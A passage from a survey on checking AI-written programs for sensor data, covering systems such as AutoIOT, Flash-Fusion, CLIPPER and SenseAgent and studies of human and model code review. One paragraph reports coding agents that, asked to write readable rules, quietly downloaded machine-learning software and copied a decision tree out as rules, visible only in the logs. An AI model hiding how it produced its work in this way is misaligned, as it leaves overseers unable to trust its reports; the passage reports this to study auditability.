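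ChainStream also tests each program in a sandbox and returns the errors, logs and output to the model for another try. Liu and colleagues compared it with other methods on 133 tasks. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the output of a program that they had written themselves. These are the results when the prompt contained no example program:

| Method | Programs that ran, first attempt | Result score, first attempt | Result score, best of five |
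|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 93.2% | 0.227 | 0.458 |
| LangChain, a popular toolkit | 77.4% | 0.188 | 0.377 |
| ChainStream without feedback | 72.2% | 0.307 | 0.529 |
| ChainStream with feedback | 94.0% | 0.442 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4o answering directly | no program | 0.306 | 0.528 |

The score compares text, so it penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, and 0.442 does not mean that 44% of the answers were right. The plain Python programs still give reason for caution, because nearly all of them ran, yet their results matched the reference less well than those of GPT-4o without a program. The test also provides little evidence about raw sensor signals, since Liu and colleagues had already converted accelerometer readings into named actions and GPS readings into places.

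### When the code is the whole decision

AutoIOT writes standing programs. In the bradycardia example, the last step compares the heart rate with 60, and the result is the answer. Checking the code, the libraries it uses and any saved weights covers everything that determines the answer to a given set of readings, unless the program itself calls a language model.

A coding agent writes similar code, but it can see the results and write more code before it selects an answer. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) compares direct inference with two kinds of coding agent. One kind can reach the data only by writing Python, which the system runs, returning the output and any errors. The other kind also gets the numbers as text.

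In both kinds, the code produces evidence and the model makes the decision. Suppose the agent's code correctly calculates a patient's heart rate for each minute of the day and prints 1,440 numbers, one of which is 57. If the model overlooks it and answers that there was no bradycardia, the answer is wrong even though the code is correct. An auditor would need to keep the code, its output and the answer, and check that the answer follows from the output. This check is not enough if the agent also had the sensor data as text, because the model may have based its answer on that data instead of the code's output.

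To avoid checking new code for every question, someone could save good agent code and reuse it as a standing program. They would first have to write the model's last step, judging what the output means, as code too.

### Systems from 2026

Newer systems mostly try to fix the places where AutoIOT's pipeline breaks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoEmbed*, deal with invented packages by taking that choice away from the model. AutoEmbed writes programs for small circuit boards with sensors attached. It searches a catalogue of real libraries and gives each candidate a score of

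(*m* + 0.1*v* + 0.1*a*) × *a*

where *m* measures how well the library's name and description match the component, *v* reflects how many versions of it exist, and *a* is zero if the library does not support the board. An incompatible library therefore always scores zero. AutoEmbed then extracts the names of the library's functions from its files and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

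AutoEmbed also tests its code on real hardware. One loop corrects the code until it compiles, and a second loads it onto the board and checks whether the device does what the user asked. Yang and colleagues report 95.7% coding accuracy on more than 350 tasks, but the system completed only 86.5% of them.

Tests on a real board are valuable because a small mismatch between the code and the hardware settings can make a device fail silently (*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, 2026). In the same study, coding agents received written notes on how to use particular hardware. Notes written by a language model helped only sometimes and could make the results worse, often by reinforcing wrong assumptions about the hardware. AutoIOT's outline has the same weakness, since a mistake in a model's own written guidance can carry over into the code.

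In November 2026, AutoIOT's lead author and colleagues reported much less favourable results for the original system in *A Self-Exploring and Self-Evolving Paradigm for Adaptive Edge AI Development* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They asked AutoIOT, AutoEmbed and a third system, IoTPilot, for a program that recognises activities from several sensors. They repeated the request 100 times and removed some of the data at random, as happens when a sensor drops out. Only 32% of the programs ran, and only 8%, a quarter of those that ran, performed about as well as one written by experts.

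The task was harder than most of AutoIOT's original ones, and the paper uses the result to argue for a new system, SE². The programs that failed did so because they could not handle a missing sensor. The older systems also never tested each sensor's code before combining it with the rest, so a fault in one sensor's code showed up only in the combined program, if at all.

SE² drops the fixed order of steps. After each step, a coordinating model chooses whether to look something up, reason, write code or test. In one case it started with a short script to find the dimensions of the data, which the request had left out. On the activity task, SE²'s programs were 26.5% more accurate than those from competing methods. To discourage unsuitable algorithms, Shen and colleagues have the model grade, on a scale of 1 to 6, how well each method in its code suits the sensor, and they use these grades in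 further training. The choice of algorithm is therefore checked by the same model that made it. Their user study again had 20 participants, nearly all of whom gave the code full marks for readability, and again they were not asked to find mistakes.

Other systems keep the model involved after the program starts running. In *Wactorz* (2026), a language model writes programs that continuously monitor a camera, a power meter or a door sensor, and a supervisor restarts them when they fail. An error that does not stop the program does not trigger a restart. The model can also write new code while the system is running, so each new version has to be checked from scratch.

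## Restricting what the program may contain

AutoIOT and the coding agents can write anything Python allows, so a checker has to be ready for any program. Some newer systems let the language model combine only a small set of permitted parts, so a computer can partly check the program before it runs.

### Why free-form code is hard to check automatically

Python offers several ways to do almost everything. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) lists four ways to select the rows of a table where a value exceeds 5. A checker looking for the step "keep the heart rates below 60" would have to recognise every such form and any loop with the same effect. Python also doesn't make programmers declare whether a variable holds text, a number or a table, so many mix-ups appear only when the faulty line runs.

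No procedure can decide certain properties for every possible program, such as whether the program will ever finish. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose many programs, from which they select the one with the fewest errors on labelled examples. They simply reject any program that exceeds a time limit.

Proof tools need the code in a stricter form. In *TrustedCode* (2026), a language model adds types to AI-written Python, then translates it into WhyML, the language of the verification tool Why3. If the tool reports errors, the model tries again, up to ten times. Any proof applies to the translation, so if the model mistranslated a line, the original Python may still be wrong.

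A fixed list of permitted steps avoids much of this. A program without loops finishes as long as each step does, and a checker only has to handle the permitted steps.

Tests on labelled examples also become stronger evidence, because fewer possible programs can fit the examples by luck. Singhal and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. Suppose a program consists of *L* symbols, each from an alphabet of *A* symbols, and it gives the right answer on all *m* labelled examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is at most

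(*L* ln *A* + ln(2*L*²/δ)) / *m*

With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% takes about 19,700 examples for a Python program of 200 characters, each chosen from 128 possible characters. It takes about 940 examples for a four-step plan with 24,000 possibilities per step (say 24 operations with 1,000 settings each). The formula describes the worst case and assumes independent examples, but neighbouring windows from one patient are not independent.

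The model may also make fewer mistakes in a restricted language. Anka, a small language for processing tables, has one form for each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result. Al Mazrouei gave Claude 3.5 Haiku ten tasks of three to five steps. It solved all ten in Anka and six in Python, where the most common mistake was reusing a variable name and losing the earlier result. This evidence is weak because it comes from only ten tasks and a small model that is now old. The paper also reports a score of 86.7% for a second model, which is impossible if the score is the share of the ten tasks solved, as the paper defines it.

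### How Flash-Fusion builds a plan

In Flash-Fusion, Patherya and colleagues limit the model to 24 operators, which are prewritten operations such as filtering rows, averaging a column or comparing two groups. Each operator is typed, meaning its definition lists the inputs it needs and the type of each. For example, the operator that splits a table needs a column, a comparison sign, a threshold and a name for the resulting group.

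The model writes no code. It produces a plan, an ordered list of operators with their settings, and the system handles each question as follows:

1. **Column profile.** When a table is loaded, the system records each column's name, type and number of distinct values. It adds the minimum, maximum, median and standard deviation for numbers, and a count of each value for categories. The model sees only this profile, so a longer recording doesn't need a longer prompt.
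2. **Scope check.** The system compares the question with the profile and the operators. It refuses if something the question needs is neither in the table nor derivable from it. For example, it can't name the bus stop with the most boardings if the table has no boarding counts.
3. **Planning.** If an earlier question used a suitable sequence of operators, a small model fills in new settings. Otherwise a large model writes a new plan.
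4. **Validation.** Ordinary code checks the plan against fixed rules.
5. **Execution.** The prewritten operators run on the full table.

The profile doesn't list units or a sampling rate, so a column of ECG readings between 0 and 2047 looks like any other column of numbers unless its name identifies it.

Engineers can test each operator once and rely on it in every later plan, which they can't do with code that a coding agent writes from scratch each time. But a fault in one operator affects every plan that uses it. Engineers also have to trust a lot of code, since the whole package has about 30,000 lines.

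Reusing old plans is also risky. The system saves a new plan's sequence of operators once the plan has run successfully, so it can reuse the sequence from a plan with a silent error when the same question is reworded.

### Which faulty plans the validator rejects

Patherya and colleagues work through a question about a university bus: "Is the northern half of the route rougher than the south?" The table has 1,219 readings, with columns for latitude and for the variance of the acceleration, a measure of how much the bus shakes. The plan has four steps:

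1. Put readings with a latitude above the median (33.7767) in a group called north. There are 609.
2. Put the other 610 in a group called south.
3. Average the acceleration variance in each group, which gives 0.3703 for the north and 0.1631 for the south.
4. Compare the averages. The difference is 0.2072, so the north is rougher.

The plan contains only the word "median", and the system calculates the value from the table, so the model can't miscopy it. Along with the answer, the user sees which column stood for roughness, where the data was split, and the two averages.

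Changing this plan slightly shows how far validation reaches.

| Fault in the plan | Validator's response |
|---|---|
| It compares the averages before computing them | Rejects it, because the averages do not exist yet |
| It uses a column called "roughness" | Rejects it, because the table has no such column |
| It averages a column of text | Rejects it, because the type is wrong |
| It uses an invented operator | Rejects it, because the operator is unknown |
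| It sorts numbers into bands of negative width | Rejects it, because the width must be positive |
| It splits by longitude instead of latitude | Accepts it |
| It attaches the name "north" to the lower latitudes | Accepts it |

The last two plans break none of the rules the paper describes, but one answers a question about east and west and the other gives the opposite of the right answer.

Two of the silent errors in the bradycardia example would probably pass as well. Comparing voltage with 60 is a valid step because both are numeric. Averaging the heart rate over a whole day is also valid. The scope check is meant to prevent the voltage mistake by working out that heart rate has to be derived from the peaks, but this depends on interpretation, and no fixed rule guarantees it. Flash-Fusion's five types are numeric, categorical, timestamp, boolean (true or false) and text. With separate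 types for millivolts and beats per minute, a validator could reject the voltage comparison automatically.

Even the correct bus plan makes a debatable choice by using the median, which puts half the readings, rather than half the road, on each side. If the bus records at regular intervals and spends longer standing still in the south, the many smooth readings from those stops lower the southern average, so the difference may partly reflect traffic. Validation can't detect this, but a person can find it by reading only four steps.

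### The benchmark and its limits

Patherya and colleagues tested Flash-Fusion on the phone recordings of Kwapisz and colleagues, the Boston heart recordings and their own bus data. They wrote 20 questions for each dataset: 4 simple look-ups, 8 that need several steps, 4 predictions and 4 that the data cannot answer. They then reworded each question twice, which brought the total from 60 to 180. They computed the reference answers with code, and a language model judged each response right or wrong. For the unanswerable questions, only an explicit refusal counted as right.

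All the systems used the same model, Qwen3-Max, for planning and writing code. The strongest competitor was ReAct, a coding agent.

| System | Right answers | Seconds per question | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Fusion | 92.2% | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| ReAct | 76.1% | 21 | 0.11 |
| AutoIOT | 40.3% | 545 | 1.7 |
| HARGPT | 27.8% | 165 | 5.6 |
| LLMSense | 25.7% | 75 | 8.3 |

ReAct scored above 95% on the look-ups and the unanswerable questions, but below 70% on the multi-step questions and predictions. Flash-Fusion must have scored at least 87% on those harder questions to reach its overall figure, so most of its lead comes from them.

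The comparison is unfair to AutoIOT. A fifth of the questions required a refusal, which AutoIOT cannot give. If it failed all of them, its score on the answerable questions was about 50%. ReAct could refuse only because the researchers added an instruction to its prompt, but they ran AutoIOT as published. AutoIOT was also designed to spend many minutes on a program for repeated use, not to answer one-off questions.

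The same people also wrote the operators, the planner's instructions and the questions. Many of the harder questions require choosing a stand-in, such as acceleration variance for roughness, so a competing system that made a different but defensible choice could be marked wrong. Using a model as the judge is probably a smaller problem, since most answers were short and had a computed reference answer.

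Removing parts of Flash-Fusion one after another helps show what produced its high score. Without saved plans, accuracy was 93.9%. It fell to 87.8% when the researchers also stopped narrowing the list of operators to suit the question, and to 74.4% when they also removed the planner's instructions and worked examples. That last score was about the same as ReAct's, although the typed operators and the validator were still in place. On this benchmark, then, the restriction alone gave no better answers than free-form Python, and much of the advantage came from telling the model how to use the operators. None of these tests removed the validator, so they don't show how many wrong answers it prevented.

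### Short lists of rules

A program can also be restricted in form. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe CLIPPER, in which a language model writes a classifier as a list of weighted rules. Each rule is a short Python function that should contain a single chain of conditions joined by "and". CLIPPER builds the list by boosting, a method that concentrates each new rule on the examples that the earlier rules got wrong:

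1. Give all *n* labelled training examples equal weight, adding up to 1, and set a default answer.
2. Draw up to 100 examples, favouring those with more weight, and ask the model for one rule that picks out a group of "yes" examples.
3. Run the rule on all the training examples. Call the total weight of the "yes" examples it matches *p*, and the total weight of the "no" examples it matches *q*.
4. If the rule separates the two well enough, keep it. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default.
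5. Lower the weight of the examples that the rule got right, raise the weight of those it got wrong, and go back to step 2.

The weight of a rule is

α = ½ ln((*p* + ε) / (*q* + ε)), where ε = 1/(2*n*)

The small number ε keeps the formula finite when a rule matches none of the "no" examples. To classify each new case, the same program adds the weights of all matching rules to the default and outputs "yes" if the total is positive.

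In one of the paper's examples, the task was to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, using 250 training examples. One candidate rule covered married people with at least a bachelor's degree who work at least 40 hours a week, and had *p* = 0.1413 and *q* = 0.0211, which gives a weight of 0.91. The model then added the condition "aged 30 or over". This lowered *q* to 0.0158 without changing *p*, so the weight rose to 1.04. Anyone with the training data can repeat this calculation for every rule in the list.

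Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a 1999 method that uses the same loop but finds each rule with a systematic search instead of a language model. They also asked the language model to write a whole classifier at once. The table gives the average error on seven datasets, in per cent.

| Number of training examples | 100 | 250 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, one rule at a time | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
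| Same model, whole classifier at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| SLIPPER, no language model | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER when there were few examples and slightly worse when there were many. An improved version of CLIPPER, whose prompt also listed the best single condition for each column, reached 21.6% with 2,000 examples. On five text-classification tasks with 750 examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER.

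These readable programs were still wrong about one time in five on the tables, and the error rate may not show what kind of mistakes they make. For stroke prediction, the lowest error was 4.9%, the same as for a program that never predicts a stroke. A bradycardia detector that never raised an alarm could also have a low error rate.

Across versions and training sizes, the median number of rules per list ranged from 4.5 to 13.5. Lists of that length are short enough to read, though readers might not find the mistakes. Some lists were much longer, with up to 74 rules. The restriction to a single chain of conditions appears only in the prompt, and the software that runs the rules accepts more general Python. Anyone relying on the restriction would need to add a check that enforces it.

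A restriction on the finished program doesn't control how the model produced it. Kumar and colleagues also gave the task to general coding agents and asked for readable if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model downloaded existing machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied out the branches as rules. This wasn't visible in the rules, and the researchers discovered it from the logs.

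None of these tests used raw sensor signals. The tables contained ready-made columns such as age and working hours. The text tests came closest when they extracted a heart rate that someone had already written in a patient's notes. Using CLIPPER on a window of 600 accelerometer readings would require first reducing the window to a few named quantities, such as the spread on each axis and the number of peaks per second. A wrong sampling rate in that step would make the peak rate wrong, but the rules would still look sensible.

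If that step is right, simple comparison rules make robustness easier to judge. The answer can change only if some quantity crosses a threshold in one of the rules, and a reader can see how close each quantity is to its threshold.

### A fixed menu of sensing actions

Rules are hard to write for activities such as walking, so the usual solution is a neural network. *SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps the network and restricts what the language model may do with it. It addresses the common problem that a network trained on some people and sensor positions often does badly on others. A correction that helps in one case can do harm in another.

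The language model in SenseAgent never sees the readings and never names an activity. It receives a report of summary figures, such as how confident the network is and how clearly the readings show the direction of gravity. It then chooses one of three routes:

- use the network's answer unchanged;
- correct for the direction of gravity, which helps when the sensor is in a new position;
- treat still and moving windows separately, with more cautious corrections.

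The language model also chooses from fixed options for which recent windows to remember and how to use any labels from the user. Ordinary code then checks the choice. For example, if the gravity evidence scores below 0.45 and the network's confidence scores at least 0.75, the code replaces the gravity correction with the cautious route.

On one of the four datasets, the gravity correction would have made results worse in 98% of cases, and the code overrode the model in 94%. Removing this check lowered the average F1 score from 0.772 to 0.576.

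On another dataset, TNDA, the check overruled the model only 4% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases the final result was worse than leaving the network alone. Zhao and colleagues call this a "no-harm" check, but it relies on indirect signs because the right answers aren't available when the system runs. Results on TNDA still improved overall, with F1 rising from 0.439 to 0.552 when both the person and the sensor position were new.

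Replacing the small planning model with the much stronger GPT-5.4 changed the F1 scores by less than 0.004. With so few options, the result depends little on which model chooses, which is useful for anyone who has to approve the system. Fixed rules would be even easier to check, but they improved on the unchanged network by an average of only 0.003, compared with 0.027 for the language model.

The choice of correction is easy to audit because every option on the menu is known in advance. The menu doesn't make it easier to audit the decision that a window of sensor data shows walking, which still comes from a learned component.

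### What the restrictions cost

Flash-Fusion's operators can't express every question. If a cardiologist asks whether the shape of a patient's heartbeats is changing, and no combination of operators measures shape, Flash-Fusion can't write a plan even though the readings contain the answer. Patherya and colleagues keep ReAct as a fallback for such questions, but its answers come from free-form code that no validator has checked, so the user needs to know which route produced an answer. Engineers can add operators, but each one is more code to test and gives the planner more to choose from. SenseAgent's model can't add corrections to its menu either, though Zhao and colleagues propose letting it write new ones as one extension.

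Flash-Fusion also loads one table at a time into memory and doesn't handle a continuous stream, so it can answer a question about yesterday's ECG but can't yet monitor a patient and raise an alarm.

A restricted language may suit some tasks badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 90% of the tasks with complicated conditions when writing Anka and 100% when writing Python. Models have also seen far less code in specialised languages than in general-purpose ones. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, mostly small open ones, on 18 specialised languages, including ones for circuit design and database queries. The languages' own checkers accepted 31% of the programs on average, but only 12% of all the programs did the task correctly. The strongest current models would presumably do better. But well over half of the accepted programs were wrong, so a checker's acceptance is weak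 evidence that a program does what someone asked.

Patherya and colleagues report the same limit for their own system, Flash-Fusion. A question that passes the scope check uses only columns that exist and calculations the system supports, but the plan may still not match what the user meant. When a word is ambiguous, Flash-Fusion picks the reading that best fits the column profile and records its choice beside the plan. Patherya and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work. In the bradycardia example, averaging the rates and averaging the intervals are both valid plans, so the doctor would have to notice in the record which one the system ran.

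## Reading the program: whether people and models find the mistakes

A readable program is safer only if people notice its mistakes. In the AutoIOT study, participants rated how readable the code was but were not asked to find mistakes in it. In other studies, mostly unrelated to sensors, people who were asked to find mistakes missed many of them.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer of the bradycardia program needs to know Python, signal processing and the equipment that made the recording, because the knowledge needed varies with the mistake.

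| Mistake | What a reader must know to notice it |
|---|---|
| One function returns a distance in readings and the next treats it as milliseconds | How the two functions fit together |
| The program averages the signal over half a second before looking for peaks | The spike of a heartbeat lasts only about a tenth of a second |
| The filter removes 60 hertz and nothing else | The engineers played some tapes at double speed, which moved the hum to 30 hertz |
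| The program always reads the first channel | Recording 114 has its two signals swapped |

The averaging step almost erases the heartbeats, because averaging over half a second reduces a triangular spike a tenth of a second wide to a tenth of its height. This mistake is hard to spot because the step looks harmless, as it would be for a room thermometer. The swapped channels are even harder to notice, because no line of code is wrong. To catch them, a reviewer needs to have read the notes on recording 114 or looked at its signal.

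A programmer, an engineer and a cardiologist could share the work, but each would have to recognise which lines need their expertise.

### Checking a description instead of the code

Users who can't program have to rely on a description, such as the manual that AutoIOT writes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well ten marketing and sales professionals could check an AI system's work from such a description. A language model, Llama 3.1, had written and run Python code for eight analyses of a hypothetical television company's sales. The participants read plain-language accounts of the methods and results, but not the code. The researchers had corrected the accounts wherever they didn't match what the code did.

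The researchers didn't plant any flaws, because each of the model's analyses already had at least one. In one task, the model had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

To encourage careful review, each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, the three best reviewers earned a bonus, and everyone had to restate the method in their own words. Together the participants reported 79 flaws, about one per person per analysis, but they found no flaw consistently. Many were noticed by only one person, and some that could lead to a bad business decision went unnoticed.

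A lack of technical training explains only part of this. Most participants failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing people know about. They were also better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. When the model had to add new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one that it had left out. A sensor program can also omit a step, such as checking whether an electrode has come loose, which leaves no faulty line for a reader to notice.

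For a second survey, Virk and Liu recruited 18 people and broke each account into numbered steps. Half of each person's tasks also listed two alternative methods for every step. With numbered steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. This is weak evidence that numbering helps, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if numbering made no difference, and the second survey also used newly generated analyses.

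When people also saw the alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed the price flaw. In four of the eight tasks, people found more flaws when they saw the alternatives, and in three they found fewer. The alternatives may have prompted some people to think harder, but others found them too technical.

### Scientists who can see the code

*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan and interviewed 14 of them. Eleven of the 14 said they run the generated code and look at the output. Five said they read it line by line, four relied on the model's own explanation of the code, and two mentioned tests. Relying on the explanation is circular, since the same model wrote the code. Most were nevertheless confident that they could catch errors.

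Some of the researchers shared their conversations with the models, and O'Brien found three failures in them. One involved a program much like a heartbeat detector. A researcher gave ChatGPT the signal-processing steps from a scientific paper: rectify the signal (make its negative values positive), smooth it, and merge events that came too close together. ChatGPT wrote a program of about 40 lines. Its smoothing window was twice the right length, and a block with the comment "merge close bursts" never merged anything. The researcher accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until the interview.

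The comment probably made the second fault harder to find, because anyone checking the program against the paper's steps would find a block for each one. In a heartbeat program, such a block might merge two detections of the same beat. If it doesn't work, the program counts extra beats, which can hide bradycardia.

Another researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of camera-control code. ChatGPT also removed the lines that switched the cameras on, and the researcher found out the next day, when there was no data from the night. Software that highlights the differences between two versions would have shown the deletion. In the third case, a researcher asked which of two blocks of code to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling, although the two blocks did different things.

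In an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, which O'Brien cites, programmers reviewed ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and missed the errors in 39% of them. O'Brien didn't measure how often researchers miss errors. Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, but readers may well pay less attention when mistakes are rare, so review isn't necessarily more reliable now.

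### Seeing how a simple model works

Perhaps the participants missed mistakes because the programs were too complicated. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people with a model that was about as simple as possible. In four randomized experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. Its shorter version was

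price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some people saw the formula and its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. A longer version used eight features of the apartment instead of two. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but in the first experiment they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see it. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

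In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula did worse again without the warning, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

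People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they still failed to correct its mistake.

These participants were members of the public who wanted a good price estimate, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers did look, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartment to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. Seeing the formula therefore helped people searching for bad inputs but hindered people judging one case at a time. For a heart monitor, this suggests that engineers should study the thresholds before anyone uses the program. At the bedside, a warning that the signal looks unusual would probably help more than showing the rules.

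Later studies give little reason to expect ordinary users to do better. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested how far the findings generalise, without repeating the experiments exactly. The researchers showed 796 people bar charts of the features that mattered most in two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. People chose correctly 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the type of chart, and 55% of the time when the bars were random. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect.

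*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) showed about half of its 280 participants how a model predicts bicycle rentals. They were not significantly more willing to use the model than the other participants. The study didn't test whether anyone noticed the model's mistakes.

Professionals have trouble too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two tools for understanding models, one of which builds models that people can read directly. The tools sometimes helped them find problems, such as missing values that someone had filled in wrongly. But the data scientists also trusted the tools too much and misused them.

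### The case for readable models

The main argument for readable models is that explanations of opaque ones can be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The imitation can't be perfect, because then nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the original in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which. A readable model doesn't have this problem, because the reader sees the rule the program actually applies, such as the line "rate < 60" in the bradycardia program.

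Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which revealed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Her claim applies mainly to data with meaningful columns, such as a table of intervals between heartbeats, rather than to three columns of raw acceleration.

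An expert can spot a dangerous rule by reading it, as a well-known medical case shows. In the 1990s, a system trained on hospital records learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records, probably because doctors treated those patients sooner and more intensively. Using the rule to decide who could safely go home would have put asthma patients at risk. A neural network trained for the same project was more accurate, but the researchers considered it too risky to use because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

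Their caution was justified. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later readable model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers believe the neural network had learned these too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system hadn't learned them. Reading one program therefore doesn't reveal what is wrong with another, even if both learned from the same data.

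*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that people should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives only if they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. It mentions the experiments on human readers only briefly, saying they had "sometimes nonintuitive results". Even occasional finds like the asthma rule are valuable, so the proposal doesn't depend on readers catching most mistakes. But the grid and pneumonia cases are successes, and nobody counted the faults that experts overlooked.

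### Review by a second language model

A language model can review code much faster than a person can. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find errors when they review documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each document contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Reviewers included the same model in a fresh session and three models from other companies.

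Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 64 of the errors (42.7%) between them. One such review combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. Small models from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

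Song's figures also show how much the two models' blind spots overlap. In the mixed pair, the original model missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses were unrelated, the number that both missed would be about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

They actually both missed 65. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer to find, but models also tend to make the same mistakes. Song cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so stronger reviewers would probably find more errors without becoming more independent.

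Habits that models share are a particular risk for sensor programs. Several models chose `find_peaks()` to detect heartbeats, and a second model with the same habit would probably approve that choice, so its approval is much weaker evidence that the program is correct than it appears to be.

Like the marketing professionals, the reviewers had trouble with omissions. On average, the original model found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the cases of missing functionality. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. On code, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.37 when it could see the original request and 0.30 when it couldn't, which fits the idea that a reviewer needs a description to compare the code with. Song didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance.

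These percentages are rough. A program checked whether each reported error matched a planted one, and it could count a report that named the right line but the wrong problem. Results also varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding between 44.7% and 56.7% of the planted errors. The code performed ordinary programming tasks, such as counting business days, and the reviewers are no longer the strongest models available.

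### What makes a program easier to review

Short programs are quicker to check. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people sets of two to ten rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one task, people checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Each extra line added about one second to the time they took to answer, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed.

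Most of CLIPPER's rule lists are about this short, while all the failures O'Brien found involved at least 40 lines of code. This comparison is only suggestive, because people may turn to a language model for long programs precisely when the task is hard.

In another task, people had to say whether changing one input would change the verdict on a recommendation. They made significantly more mistakes than when they only had to apply the rules. A reviewer judging robustness has to answer the same kind of question, so even if a program is easy to follow for one window, it may still be hard to tell how small changes in the readings would affect its answer.

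The evidence on whether named steps help readers is mixed. Numbered steps seemed to help the marketing professionals notice a simple flaw, but in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name. With a label above a step, readers can see what to look for without having to find a definition elsewhere. Python functions may have both effects, since a good name helps but the reader still has to find the function and check that it does what its name suggests.

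Visible thresholds and weights helped the people who looked for faults, as with the bathrooms and the asthma rule. Similarly, a sampling rate of 200 should be easier to check against the recording's header file if it is on its own line at the top of the program than if it is a bare 200 inside a formula, though none of these studies tested this.

The argument for avoiding learned components is based more on logic than on experiments. Nobody can find a mistake by reading a neural network's weights, but we can't infer from this how many mistakes people would find in a readable replacement.

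None of these experiments measured how many errors planted in a sensor program a cardiologist or an engineer would find. Researchers could test this fairly easily by putting a wrong sampling rate, a merging step that does nothing and a missing check for loose electrodes into the bradycardia program, then giving one group the Python code and another a short plan like Flash-Fusion's. Some reviewers should also get a correct program, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

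## Running the program on recordings: silent errors and the tests that reveal them

Mistakes that reviewers overlook in the code may still show up in its results. If someone runs a heart-rate program on a recording of a patient whose pulse they know, they can spot a wrong answer without knowing any Python. But they need something to compare the answer with, because a faulty program often finishes normally and returns a believable number.

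### How often code that runs is wrong

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted silent errors in general data analysis. They gave 1,054 tasks to DS-STAR, a coding agent that repeatedly checks its own work. It scored zero on 580, and in 405 of those (38% of all tasks) it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any problem. In one of these 405 cases, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It instead paired every row of the first with every row of the second, which produced a table of 25 rows instead of five.

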